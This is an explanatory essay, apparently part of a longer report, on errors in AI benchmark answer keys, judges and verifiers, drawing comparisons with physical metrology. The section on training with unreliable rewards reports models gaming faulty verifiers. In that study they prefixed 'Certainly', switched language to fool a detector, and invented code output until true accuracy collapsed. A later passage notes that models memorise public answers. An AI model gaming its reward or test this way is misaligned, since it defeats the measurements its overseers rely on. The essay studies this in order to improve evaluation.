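Expert review is slow and expensive, which is a reason to have language models repair faulty questions instead. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BenchMarker* using TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Their tool uses language models to check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules from education research, such as having only one right answer and plausible wrong options. They gave three models the questions and the flaws the tool had found, and asked for corrected versions.

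| Model | Questions with two or more flaws | Questions with no flaws afterwards | Questions with a new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% before, 64% after | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% before, 64% after | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% before, 68% after | 26% | 62% |

The repairs helped overall, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. Most of the 19 rules used to identify flaws concern clarity and style, so a new flaw seldom means that the answer key is wrong.

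The tool also makes mistakes. Its best single model for checking the writing rules agreed with human reviewers on 82% of decisions, while a checker that never reported a flaw would have agreed on 74%. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, point out that no experts confirmed the results of the repairs. Because the tool makes 19 checks per question, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a question satisfied 15 rules before the repair and the tool wrongly reported a violation in 5% of checks, independently, it would find a "new" flaw in 54% of questions that had none. The true rate of damage could therefore be well below 56–68%.

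Revising a benchmark can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro used language models to expand MMLU's questions with extra options that were meant to be wrong. According to BenchMarker, the share of questions with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", and one of the added options is "does not change". Models' scores fell, as intended, but on this question they fell only because the models' answers were split between two equally good options.

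Repairing a question can also change what it tests. Moore and Diana describe a 2025 pilot in which a system revised 20 economics questions. Experts rated 17 of the revised questions flawless, but only 14 still tested the intended content. They advise researchers to keep both versions of every question and to have reviewers judge them without knowing which is the revision.

### Comparing the rules

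| Step | Kilogram | WorkBench | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a change | Laboratories with published experiments | Two of the benchmark's makers | A panel of models |
| What decides it | A formula, then a task group's review | The makers' judgment | Agreement of two lexicographers out of three |
| How old results carry over | Users subtract a fixed amount | Researchers rerun the model | A program rescores saved answers |
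| Limit on a change | 5 µg per kilogram | None | None |
| What the record contains | All measurements and uncertainties | A list of corrections and counts of affected tasks | Every reviewer's choice |

A formula calculates the new consensus value from the results of qualifying laboratories. To qualify, a laboratory must publish its experiment in a peer-reviewed journal with a detailed account of the uncertainties. Unlike a challenger in audit-then-score, it can't argue for a particular outcome. The rules are not purely scientific, however. Chinese Taipei took part in 2024 with an experiment about as accurate as the French one, but its result did not count towards the mean because it is not a member state of the BIPM.

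AI benchmarks are more open to revision. Philippov and colleagues needed no permission to correct another team's labels, and others can revise their corrections. This lets outsiders fix errors that the makers ignore, but it can leave several versions of a benchmark in use.

The two procedures require different evidence because they correct different kinds of error. A laboratory that measures well moves the average a little, without having to show that the old consensus value was wrong. Anyone who changes an answer key has to show that a particular answer is wrong. This was often easy in WorkBench, since any reader can see that a meeting ending at 6:30 breaks a 6 pm limit. Deciding what "study" means in a sentence takes judgment, so lexEN needed several experts and a voting rule.

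After a revision, old mass measurements are much easier to convert than old benchmark scores. A mass revision changes every calibration by the same proportion, so if the owner of a 1-kilogram weight subtracts 5 µg, the owner of a 500-gram weight subtracts 2.5 µg. No single correction works for a benchmark, because the change in a model's score depends on which answers it gave. Suppose two models each match 90 of the 100 answers in a benchmark's key, and the maintainers then correct four errors in the key. A model that had given the right answers to those four questions rises to 94, while one that had matched the errors falls to 86.

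Converting a score from one set of labels to another requires the model's saved answers. The lexEN team's software saves these answers and scores them against the original labels, the other team's corrections and the lexEN team's own corrections, so any difference between the scores is due entirely to the labels. Rescoring works only if the questions stay the same. Styles and Miller had to run GPT-4 again on tasks whose wording they had changed, and they advise against comparing 2024 scores with 2026 scores.

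Metrologists have also corrected past results. To use the 2016 comparison after the redefinition, Stock and Davidson raised its results by 16.6 µg, because the laboratories had used an older and slightly smaller value of *h*. They then subtracted 3.6 µg for dirt on the BIPM's cylinders. But the task group did not correct the 2019 and 2021 comparisons for PTB's error. Benchmark maintainers who save models' answers can use a program to rescore every past result in minutes.

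The kilogram's records preserve failures better than those of AI benchmarks. In the 2024 comparison, China's national institute obtained results for its two standards that disagreed by 195 µg. The institute checked its work and found no error, and the BIPM could not explain the difference either. They agreed to leave one standard out of the calculation, but the report still lists the measurement and explains the decision, so a later reader can reconsider it.

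The lexEN label file comes with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the contents and that changes if anyone alters a single character. Philippov and colleagues promise never to edit the published version. They will release corrections as lexEN-v2, with its own hash, and keep version 1 available. If a paper gives the version and the hash, readers can identify exactly which answers produced its scores, much as they can find the consensus value on a calibration certificate.

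None of these benchmarks has an equivalent of the three washed cylinders. Styles and Miller have kept no private tasks, and WorkBench's answers have been public since 2024, so they can't tell how much of the newer models' success is due to memorization. It would help if maintainers reserved a small set of well-checked questions and used them only every few years. If models' scores rose on the public questions but not on the reserved ones, memorization would be a likely cause.

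### Whether an answer key needs a cap

The 5 µg limit suits the kilogram because it protects users from a jump that later measurements may reverse, as seems likely with the full change in 2026. It also does them little harm, since moving 5 of the 7.9 µg removed most of the discrepancy, and the remaining 2.9 µg is small compared with the stated uncertainty of 20 µg.

Benchmark users might want the same protection, because a sudden revision makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, and a careless audit could replace many good answers with bad ones. Some of the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam are debatable, and a cap would have limited how many took effect at once.

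But a cap corrects only part of an error, and a wrong answer usually can't be partly corrected. If maintainers know that eight answers are wrong and correct five, the other three stay wrong. An answer key also has no stated uncertainty to cover the remaining error. Had Styles and Miller limited the change in GPT-4's score to 5 points instead of 8, they would have had to leave in place errors that lost it credit for about 21 tasks. They would also have had to choose which errors to keep, and a different choice could have favoured a different model. If developers used the same key as a reward signal, they would keep training models towards answers they knew were false.

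A cap is also less necessary for benchmarks, because maintainers can correct all the known errors at once and report each model's score on both the old and corrected versions for a year or so. Laboratories, by contrast, need a single kilogram at any given time, because a weight certified in one country has to agree with a balance in another.

The review that comes before the cap is worth copying. Maintainers could decide in advance that if a revision changes more than, say, 2% of the answers, people outside the team must check a random sample of the changes before release. If they find problems, the maintainers should delay the whole version. This guards against a careless audit without keeping answers known to be wrong. The threshold should be based on the share of answers changed, not the change in scores, because gains and losses can cancel out.

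Gradual change does make sense for questions on which competent experts disagree. For 183 of the 307 reviewed items that lexEN kept, only two of the three lexicographers chose the winning sense. Under the majority rule, if one of those two changes their mind, that can overturn the label or remove the item. Because the team published every individual choice, others could instead give two-thirds of a point for the majority's sense and one-third for the dissenter's. If a fourth lexicographer then sided with the dissenter, each sense would earn half a point, a shift of one-sixth. This scoring would suit the finer distinctions between dictionary senses, but not clear-cut cases such as the meeting that ended at 6:30.

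## How errors in a reference carry over to the verifier tested on it

Even a well-maintained answer key contains some errors. A verifier's score on the key is the share of items on which the two agree, but people usually read it as the share the verifier gets right. Simple algebra gives the difference between these two figures and an upper limit on it.

### Agreement with a faulty key

Suppose that a fact-checker labels claims as true or false, and so does the answer key. Let *a* be the share of claims the fact-checker labels correctly and *r* the share the key labels correctly. With only two labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, so that the fact-checker is no more likely to err where the key is wrong than where it is right, the measured agreement is

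*m* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

For *a* = 0.98 and *r* = 0.95, this is 0.931 + 0.001, or 93.2%. The fact-checker loses almost five points because of errors in the key. A perfect fact-checker would score 95%, since it would disagree with the key wherever the key is wrong.

Suppose another fact-checker repeats every error in the key, perhaps because its developers trained it on the same labels. It is right on only 95% of the claims but scores 100%, five points more than the perfect fact-checker.

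These cases mark the limits. Where the key is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. Measured and true accuracy can therefore differ only because of the items where the key is wrong, which are a share 1 − *r* of the total. Let *x* be the share of all items on which the verifier repeats an error in the key, and *y* the share on which the verifier is right and the key is wrong. Then

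*m* − *a* = *x* − *y*.

Since *x* and *y* add up to at most 1 − *r*, the verifier's score can't differ from its true accuracy by more than 1 − *r*. This holds for any number of possible answers and however the verifier's errors relate to the key's. A verifier that scores 93.2% on a key that is 95% right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 88.2% to 98.2%.

A score higher than *r* is a warning that the verifier has repeated some of the key's errors. A verifier that repeats none of them can match this key on at most 95% of the items. One that scores 97% must have repeated errors on at least 2% of the items, or two-fifths of the key's errors.

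Testing on more items doesn't reduce the error that comes from the key. With 10,000 items, a score of 93.2% has a 95% sampling interval of about half a point either way, because 1.96 × √(0.932 × 0.068/10,000) is 0.0049. A million items would reduce that to a twentieth of a point, but errors in the key could still shift the score by five points.

Scores against a flawed key are safer for ranking verifiers than for measuring their accuracy, provided all the verifiers' errors are independent of the key's. If the key is right on 95% of the items (*r* = 0.95), each extra point of true accuracy then adds 0.9 points to the score, so the ranking is correct. If the errors are not independent, two verifiers that are each right on 95% of the items can score 100% and 90%. The first errs only where the key is wrong, so it always agrees with the key. The second is right on those items but errs on another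 5%, so it disagrees with the key on 10%. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports the same pattern in simulated medical tests. Comparisons were strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not.

It is often a mistake to assume that a reference and a verifier make independent errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that some items are harder to label than others, and a claim that confuses the people making the answer key may also confuse a fact-checker. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a reference test detects only half of infected patients and a new test detects 80%. Of 100 infected patients, the reference finds 50. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test finds 40 of those 50, which gives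 the correct figure of 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, it finds 48 of the 50 and appears to detect 96%. That figure is too high because the reference has left out most of the patients the new test misses.

A small error rate in the key can also badly distort figures for a rare category. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false and the key mislabels 2% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones. It then lists 68 claims as false, 49 correctly and 19 wrongly. A perfect fact-checker flags only 49 of those 68, so it appears to miss 28% of false claims even though the key is 98% right. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, used simulations to show that many common measures of accuracy shift with the rarity of the category and the kind of error in the reference.

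### When a tested judge grades other models

Developers often test an AI judge on an answer key and then use the judge to grade other models. If the key is 95% right and the judge agrees with 95% of it, the judge's true accuracy could be as low as 90%. If its accuracy is also 90% on another model's answers, that model's pass rate could be off by ten points. If developers then train a smaller judge that agrees with the first on 95% of items, the smaller judge could be right on only 85%, even though each judge agreed with its own reference 95% of the time.

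In a traceable chain of calibrations, the certificate has to state the combined uncertainty of all the steps. Laboratories calculate it by adding the squares of the uncertainties at each step and taking the square root of the sum. AI developers can do the same only if the errors at different steps are independent.

Judges' errors can have a common source, such as the copied labels that Land and Bikel found, so using several judges helps less than one might expect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites one in which the errors of nine leading AI judges overlapped so much that the judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Unless developers have measured the overlap, the cautious course is to add the error rates themselves, which gives 15% for the key and the two judges.

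### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If a judge's error rates are known, they can be removed from its results. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model is right on a share θ of questions, the judge's pass rate is

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀),

and solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

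θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's index, *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI judges, using a small set of human labels to estimate their sensitivity and specificity. In one of its examples, these are 0.9 and 0.7. A model that is right half the time then gets a pass rate of 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%, which the formula corrects to (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, or 50%. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a pass rate of 84%. The judge overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

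The correction adds uncertainty. With 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels, half of them for right answers, the corrected 50% has a 95% interval of about ±10 points. The uncorrected 60% would have an interval of ±3 points, and the true value would lie well outside it. Using the 200 labels to score the model directly would have given an interval of about ±7 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge whose two rates are equal must be right at least 85% of the time before correcting its verdicts can beat direct scoring with the same number of labels.

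The team also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they studied, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they tried there was accurate enough to beat direct scoring by people, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

The formula also requires the judge's error rates to be the same for the answers it grades as for the answers people labelled. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 come from model A, which is right 50% of the time. Model B is right 55% of the time, but its answers are terse, and on these the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. B's pass rate is 53%. Correcting it with the rates from A gives 38%, so B appears 12 points worse than A when it is 5 points better.

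Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when two judges graded two small models on MMLU-Pro questions. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying the rates from one model to both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch, so Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and reporting it. Similar values of *J* don't rule out a reversal, since *J* is 0.6 for both models in the example above.

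Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the AI judge's pass rate and adds the average difference between human and AI verdicts on a labelled sample. In Fiedler's simulations, a version that used labels for each model stayed reliable even with poor judges. Lee and colleagues show that the basic method gives wrong estimates if correct answers are more common in the labelled sample than in the test. Labelling a random sample of each model's own answers avoids both problems but requires more labels.

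Both methods treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose the labels are wrong for 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, independently of the judge. In a labelled set with equal numbers of each, the judge's sensitivity then appears to be 0.87 instead of 0.9, and its specificity 0.67 instead of 0.7. When the team corrects the 84% pass rate of the model that is right 90% of the time, it gets

(0.84 − 0.33)/0.54 = 94.4%.

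A model that is right 97% of the time would come out at an impossible 102%.

The bias goes the other way if the judge repeats the errors in the labels. The judge then appears perfect, so the correction changes nothing. If it misjudges 5% of both right and wrong answers, the model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and the team reports this as accurate. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which presents another way of calibrating AI judges, acknowledges that its method inherits the limitations of the human labels.

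Medical statisticians have formulas that correct for a faulty reference if its error rates are known. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) compared two of them in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*. In one example, a test for precancerous cells had an apparent sensitivity of 0.65 when judged against biopsies, which miss about a quarter of cases. One formula raised the figure to 0.89 and the other lowered it to 0.50. In simulations, the first formula was accurate when the test's errors were independent of the reference's, but neither formula worked when the errors were clearly correlated. The 0.89 is therefore reliable only if the test's errors are independent of the biopsy's.

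### Training on unreliable rewards

Wrong verdicts can do more harm in training than in testing, because the model adapts to them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours attempts that score above the average for the same question.

A right attempt earns the reward with probability *q*₁ and a wrong one with probability 1 − *q*₀, so right attempts earn *J* more on average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share *p* of wrong attempts changes over time:

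d*p*/d*t* = −η(*J*/σ)*p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is above 0, wrong attempts die out, and the verifier's errors only slow this down. If *J* is 0, the model drifts without improving, and if *J* is negative, wrong attempts take over. The team's experiments on Python programming showed the same boundary.

This result is reassuring only for random errors. A verifier that wrongly marks a random 5% of attempts has a *J* of 0.9. But a wrong entry in an answer key causes the same error every time the question comes up. On that question, correct attempts get no reward and attempts that match the key do, so *J* is negative, however accurate the rest of the key is.

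Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also studied random errors. They trained the model Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and reversed all the test results for some groups of attempts. Without errors, the average score late in training was 0.890. It fell by less than 1 point with up to 20% of groups reversed, and by 2 points with 30%. The intervals are wide, and the one at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a key with permanent errors would do.

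Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Rechecking the reference answers was the only remedy that helped, since correcting for the verifier's error rates did not help even when the researchers supplied the true rates.

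The worst results occur when a model can learn to trigger a wrong acceptance. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a verifier that was perfect except for one planted fault:

| Fault in the verifier | What the model learned | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a random share of right answers | To solve the sums | Mostly slower learning |
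| Rejects right answers written in English | To answer in Chinese, or to confuse the language detector | Slower learning |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To begin with "Certainly" | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write code and invent its output | Fell almost to zero |

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and learning stopped early. When the team halved the range to accept errors on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse. Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step largely repaired the cases where learning had stopped early, but preventing the collapse required one at every second step.

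These faults were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a test suite in actual use that accepted some faulty programs, and found that the problem did not grow during training. The average was still misleading, because nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The two results are compatible because a trick that exploits a gap in one problem's tests, unlike "python", may not work on other problems.

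Developers can't rely on training records to find out which kind of fault they have. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so somebody has to check a sample of the answers independently. In the paper's experiments, feedback from partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

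### Whether benchmark items behave like real cases

A verifier can score well against a perfect answer key and still do badly in use if the test items differ from real cases. In laboratory medicine, the property that prevents this is called commutability. A reference material is commutable if different measuring methods respond to a given amount of a substance in it as they do to the same amount in a patient's sample.

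Suppose a hospital's fast method reads 5% lower than a slow, accurate method on patients' blood, but 20% lower on a processed reference material. The hospital calibrates the fast method to read the reference correctly, which multiplies every result by 1/0.80. Patients' results then come out at 0.95/0.80, or 19% too high instead of 5% too low, even though the reference's stated value was right.

*Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* examined materials for checking blood tests that help diagnose heart attacks. A material is commutable for a test if it behaves like patient samples in that test. The control materials from a quality-assessment programme were not commutable for any of the tests, with biases from −83% to 944%, but pooled serum left over from patients was commutable for all of them.

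Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs*, show how to check for the problem. They made three reference materials for metals in blood by breaking up the cells, adding metals and freeze-drying the result. Laboratories measured these alongside 42 samples of ordinary blood, using both slow and fast methods. The team compared the difference between methods on the reference materials with the difference on ordinary blood. Most comparisons were inconclusive because the permitted discrepancy was so small. For lead in one material, a conclusive answer would have required more than 80,000 samples. The team therefore allowed a larger discrepancy, calculated how much uncertainty this added, and judged the materials still fit for use.

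Commutability depends on the measurement methods as well as the reference material, so a benchmark may suit one verifier and mislead users about another. Benchmark items are often tidier than real cases. DeepFact's hidden test items, for example, were mostly sentences with one planted error, and a fact-checker might find these easier or harder than the mistakes AI systems make on their own. Real cases can also change over time. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably more convincing.

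Developers can copy the laboratory procedure by having experts carefully check a verifier's verdicts on both benchmark items and cases from actual use. Suppose the verifier is right on 96% of 400 benchmark items and 88% of 200 cases from use. The 8-point difference has a 95% interval of about 5 points either way, so the benchmark overstates the verifier's accuracy in use. If the experts have enough cases, they should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because a verifier can become too lenient on some material and too strict on other material with little change in overall accuracy.

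### What a stated accuracy should include

*Metrology for AI* (2019) argues that AI researchers should treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and report whether it is precise enough to detect the differences they claim. For a verifier, that means reporting the errors in the answer key as well as the sampling interval.

Rechecking a random sample of the key gives the missing figure without assuming that errors are independent. Suppose a fact-checker agrees with 93.2% of 10,000 labels. Experts recheck 400 items chosen at random, including items on which the fact-checker and the key agree, and find 20 wrong labels. The fact-checker repeated 5 of these errors and was right on the other 15. The estimate of *x* − *y* is (5 − 15)/400, or −2.5 points, so the corrected accuracy is 95.7%. Its 95% interval is about 2.2 points either way, mostly because the recheck was small. The formula for independent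 errors would have given 98%, which is too high because the fact-checker shared a quarter of the key's errors. The experts can make mistakes too, so the statement should include how they reached their decisions.

An evaluation of a verifier should also explain what the reference represents. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for infections at the roots of teeth, gives an example. If dentists label the same X-ray that the AI system reads, agreement shows that the system finds what dentists see in the picture, but not that it detects the disease. Labels from a separate 3D scan are independent of the X-ray, but these scans miss about one case in ten. Similarly, if a fact-checker and the people who labelled its test set read the same documents, their agreement doesn't show that the documents are correct.

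A useful statement for this fact-checker might therefore read as follows:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the key | 93.2% of 10,000 claims, key version 2 |
| Errors in the key | 5% of 400 randomly rechecked labels, a quarter of them repeated by the fact-checker |
| Corrected accuracy on the benchmark | 95.7% ± 2.2 points |
| Accuracy on real cases | 88% ± 4.5 points, from 200 recent claims |
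| Kinds of error | Share of true claims accepted and of false claims rejected, each with an interval |
| What the labels represent | Whether the supplied documents support the claim |

If the fact-checker also provides rewards for training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring its errors on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training. They also recommend trying to fool it, since a random sample may contain no example of a trick the model later learns. People choosing a fact-checker should give most weight to its accuracy on real cases, even though this was measured on only 200 claims.

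## Where the comparison with physical measurement fails

Reporting a fact-checker's accuracy with an interval treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument. This is useful up to a point, but AI developers can borrow only some of the methods of physical measurement, because answer keys differ from physical constants and AI models differ from measuring instruments.

### Benchmarks as instruments

*Metrology for AI*, by Chris Welty, Praveen Paritosh and Lora Aroyo of Google, applies the comparison to WS353, a test of whether a program can judge how similar two words are. The test's makers had at least 13 people rate each of 353 word pairs from 0 to 10 and averaged the ratings. Developers score a program by how closely its ranking of the pairs matches the ranking by average rating, with 1 for a perfect match.

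Only the pair "tiger" and "tiger" has an undisputed answer, so the researchers could not calculate the accuracy of the ratings and measured their consistency instead. The average rating for "precedent" and "antecedent" was 6.04, but some raters gave the pair 9.5 and others 0. The researchers also showed people two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar. The answers agreed with the original ratings 95% of the time only when the pairs' averages differed by at least 1.8. About 46% of the differences between pairs' averages are smaller than that, so much of the ranking is close to arbitrary.

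Four published programs had scored 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841. When the researchers compared each program with every rater separately, the results varied so much between raters that no difference between programs was statistically significant. This test was probably too strict, because it ignored that the same raters judged all four programs. A rater with unusual opinions lowers every program's score and hardly affects the differences between them. The researchers also collected the ratings twice more. The scores fell by 0.08 to 0.10 the first time and by 0.15 to 0.18 the second, but the programs stayed in the same order. The ranking may therefore be sound, but a score of 0.74 means little unless readers know which set of ratings produced it.

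In the first repeat, the average rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, had been prominent in peace talks in the years before the original test and died long before the repeat. The association itself had probably faded, so the first raters were not necessarily wrong.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) outlines a general theory of when a number can represent a property of an AI system, but reports no measurements. If one stone is heavier than a second, and the second is heavier than a third, the first is heavier than the third. "More capable" may not work this way. Suppose three models rank A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. A then beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. An average score would still put the models in order, but the order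 would depend on how much weight each task received.

Other papers have called for a metrology of AI, including *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 benchmarks and found that few attempted traceable calibration. Only 38% of the benchmarks explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

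### What the word "standard" adds

A standard can be a kilogram weight or a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as one published by the International Organization for Standardization. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) discuss the second kind in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They argue that companies and governments give AI evaluations unearned authority by describing them in the language of standards.

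Documentary standards get their authority from the process used to write them. Subject experts take part, and many standards bodies have rules for voting, balanced representation and handling objections. For a child's car seat, a committee would first agree on what the seat must withstand, and a laboratory would then test seats against that requirement. An AI company, by contrast, can write its own child-safety test and announce a score of 95%, even though nobody outside the company has agreed on what the test should cover or what score is high enough. The company can also choose the tests that suit its models from the many competing ones.

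Abdu and Jacobs quote the ARC Prize Foundation, which develops AI benchmarks, as saying that evaluations "generate ground truth about model capabilities and progress". They also discuss testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that testing was much less developed for AI than for aeroplanes and cars, and asked for funding for measurement research. They interpret his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation, but he doesn't ask for a delay in the passage they quote. They don't measure whether the language of standards has changed any policy decision.

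Their warning also applies to metrology's vocabulary. People trust the kilogram because laboratories publish their uncertainties, compare their results and follow rules agreed in advance. A company that calls its answer key a "gold standard" or its AI judge "calibrated" may have done none of this. Abdu and Jacobs doubt that making evaluations more like standards would be enough, partly because it would strengthen the evaluations' claim to authority. They want standards to be agreed before evaluations are written, and the public interest to be represented in writing both.

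### Questions without a single answer

Physicists assume that the gravitational constant G has one value, so when two laboratories' results conflict, at least one has made an error. But two people who disagree about how similar "precedent" and "antecedent" are may both have defensible opinions. An answer key with many questions like this has no definite error rate.

Metrologists can offer a partial reply, because many physical quantities are also imprecisely defined. Sound travels through dry air at about 331 metres per second at 0 °C and about 343 at 20 °C, so "the speed of sound in air" has no single value unless the temperature is given. JCGM uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in a definition. No measurement of the quantity can have a smaller uncertainty than this. Specifying the temperature reduces it, and specifying the humidity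 reduces it further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the philosopher Paul Teller argues that removing such vagueness completely would take an infinite amount of detail.

Benchmark makers can treat a vague question the same way. Paris has about 2 million inhabitants within the city limits and over 10 million in the whole urban area, so a question about its population should specify the area or accept both answers. Adding detail also helps explain why experts disagree. If they agree once the question specifies the city limits, the vague wording caused the disagreement. If they still disagree, one of them may be wrong, or the question may depend on a judgment that more detail can't settle.

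The reply fails for some concepts. The encyclopedia describes work by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt on ideas such as poverty and the quality of doctoral programmes, which have too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing some of their meaning. The helpfulness of a chatbot's answer is probably another such concept. A long answer with one small mistake may help an expert, who will notice it, but mislead a beginner. Benchmark makers can score accuracy, completeness and brevity separately, but to combine the scores they must decide how much each matters. That decision is a stipulation, which no later measurement can show to be false. Makers should therefore publish the weights they chose, and auditors should count disagreements about them separately from wrong answers.

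### Agreement between models with shared training data

Language models learn from many of the same texts, so they can all pick up the same common misconception. A Kibble balance and a silicon sphere have much less in common, which makes their agreement on the Planck constant much stronger evidence than agreement between two models.

*Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) uses the Avogadro constant to explain why independent methods matter. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin calculated the constant from Brownian motion, the random jostling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan calculated it by measuring the electron's charge with oil drops and dividing the charge of a mole of electrons by the result. Because Brownian motion was Perrin's evidence but a source of noise in Millikan's experiment, a mistake in the theory of Brownian motion was unlikely to produce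 the same wrong value in both.

Isaac adds that both methods assumed matter consists of particles, so their agreement on the value did not independently confirm that assumption. Agreement also has limited precision, since Millikan's error in the electron's charge carried over to the Avogadro constant.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models share errors. Suppose two models each get 10% of a set of true-or-false questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If half of each model's errors are shared, both are right on 85% and both are wrong on 5%, so about 5.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. That is about 4.6 times the share in the independent case, although each model is as accurate as before.

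The best reply is that physicists don't get independence automatically either. The BIPM's working standards wore down together, and Raymond Birge's six values of the Planck constant all relied on the same wrong value for the electron's charge. Two methods are independent if they wouldn't fail for the same reason, and AI developers can look for such methods too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends checking measurements with different instruments or physical principles. Developers can, for instance, compare a language model's answer to an arithmetic problem with the output of an ordinary program. But if the model also wrote the program, both may rest on the same misreading of the problem.

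*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes replacing a faulty grader with one that failed in different ways. The original grader checked for matching text and signs of refusal, and was right only 68.8% of the time. For example, it missed the denial when a model correctly said that something was "not a real syndrome". The researchers replaced this grader with programs that checked clear-cut facts and a language model that classified open-ended answers. One researcher then reviewed 80 randomly chosen items and agreed with the new grader on 75.

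The new grader was too generous in two of the other five disagreements and too strict in three. The researchers took this as a sign that it had no systematic bias, but five disagreements are too few to show that. The agreement rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%. Still, a human reviewer who samples items at random can find errors that two automatic graders share.

### Models that respond to being measured

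Measuring G does not change it. Physicists may steer their results towards an expected value, but a careful later experiment can still find the right one. An AI model can change because of the test, since its developers may train it on the questions or choose whichever version scores best. Perrier points out that we normally assume a property stays fairly stable while we measure it, which may not be true of a system that continues to learn.

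Suppose a model scores 70 on a public test of 100 tax questions. After further training it scores 95, but only 75 on 100 new questions of similar difficulty. It has probably become somewhat better at tax and also learned some of the public answers. We can't separate these two effects using the public score alone.

The comparison is weaker here than for the other objections. Using a mass standard can change it too, and reserved questions could serve the same purpose as the BIPM's rarely used cylinders. But wear on a cylinder is accidental, and nobody adjusts the cylinder to produce a better result. AI developers deliberately adjust a model to raise its score, so they also select for any behavior that exploits a fault in the scoring.

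Reserved questions also don't reveal every kind of exploitation. If the makers wrote both sets of questions under a rule that the shorter answer is always better, a model that has learned to be brief will do well on both. Earlier audits found that some models agree with wrong labels far more often than others do. To detect a bad rule, people have to judge some answers without using it.

### Correcting a reference with the systems it approved

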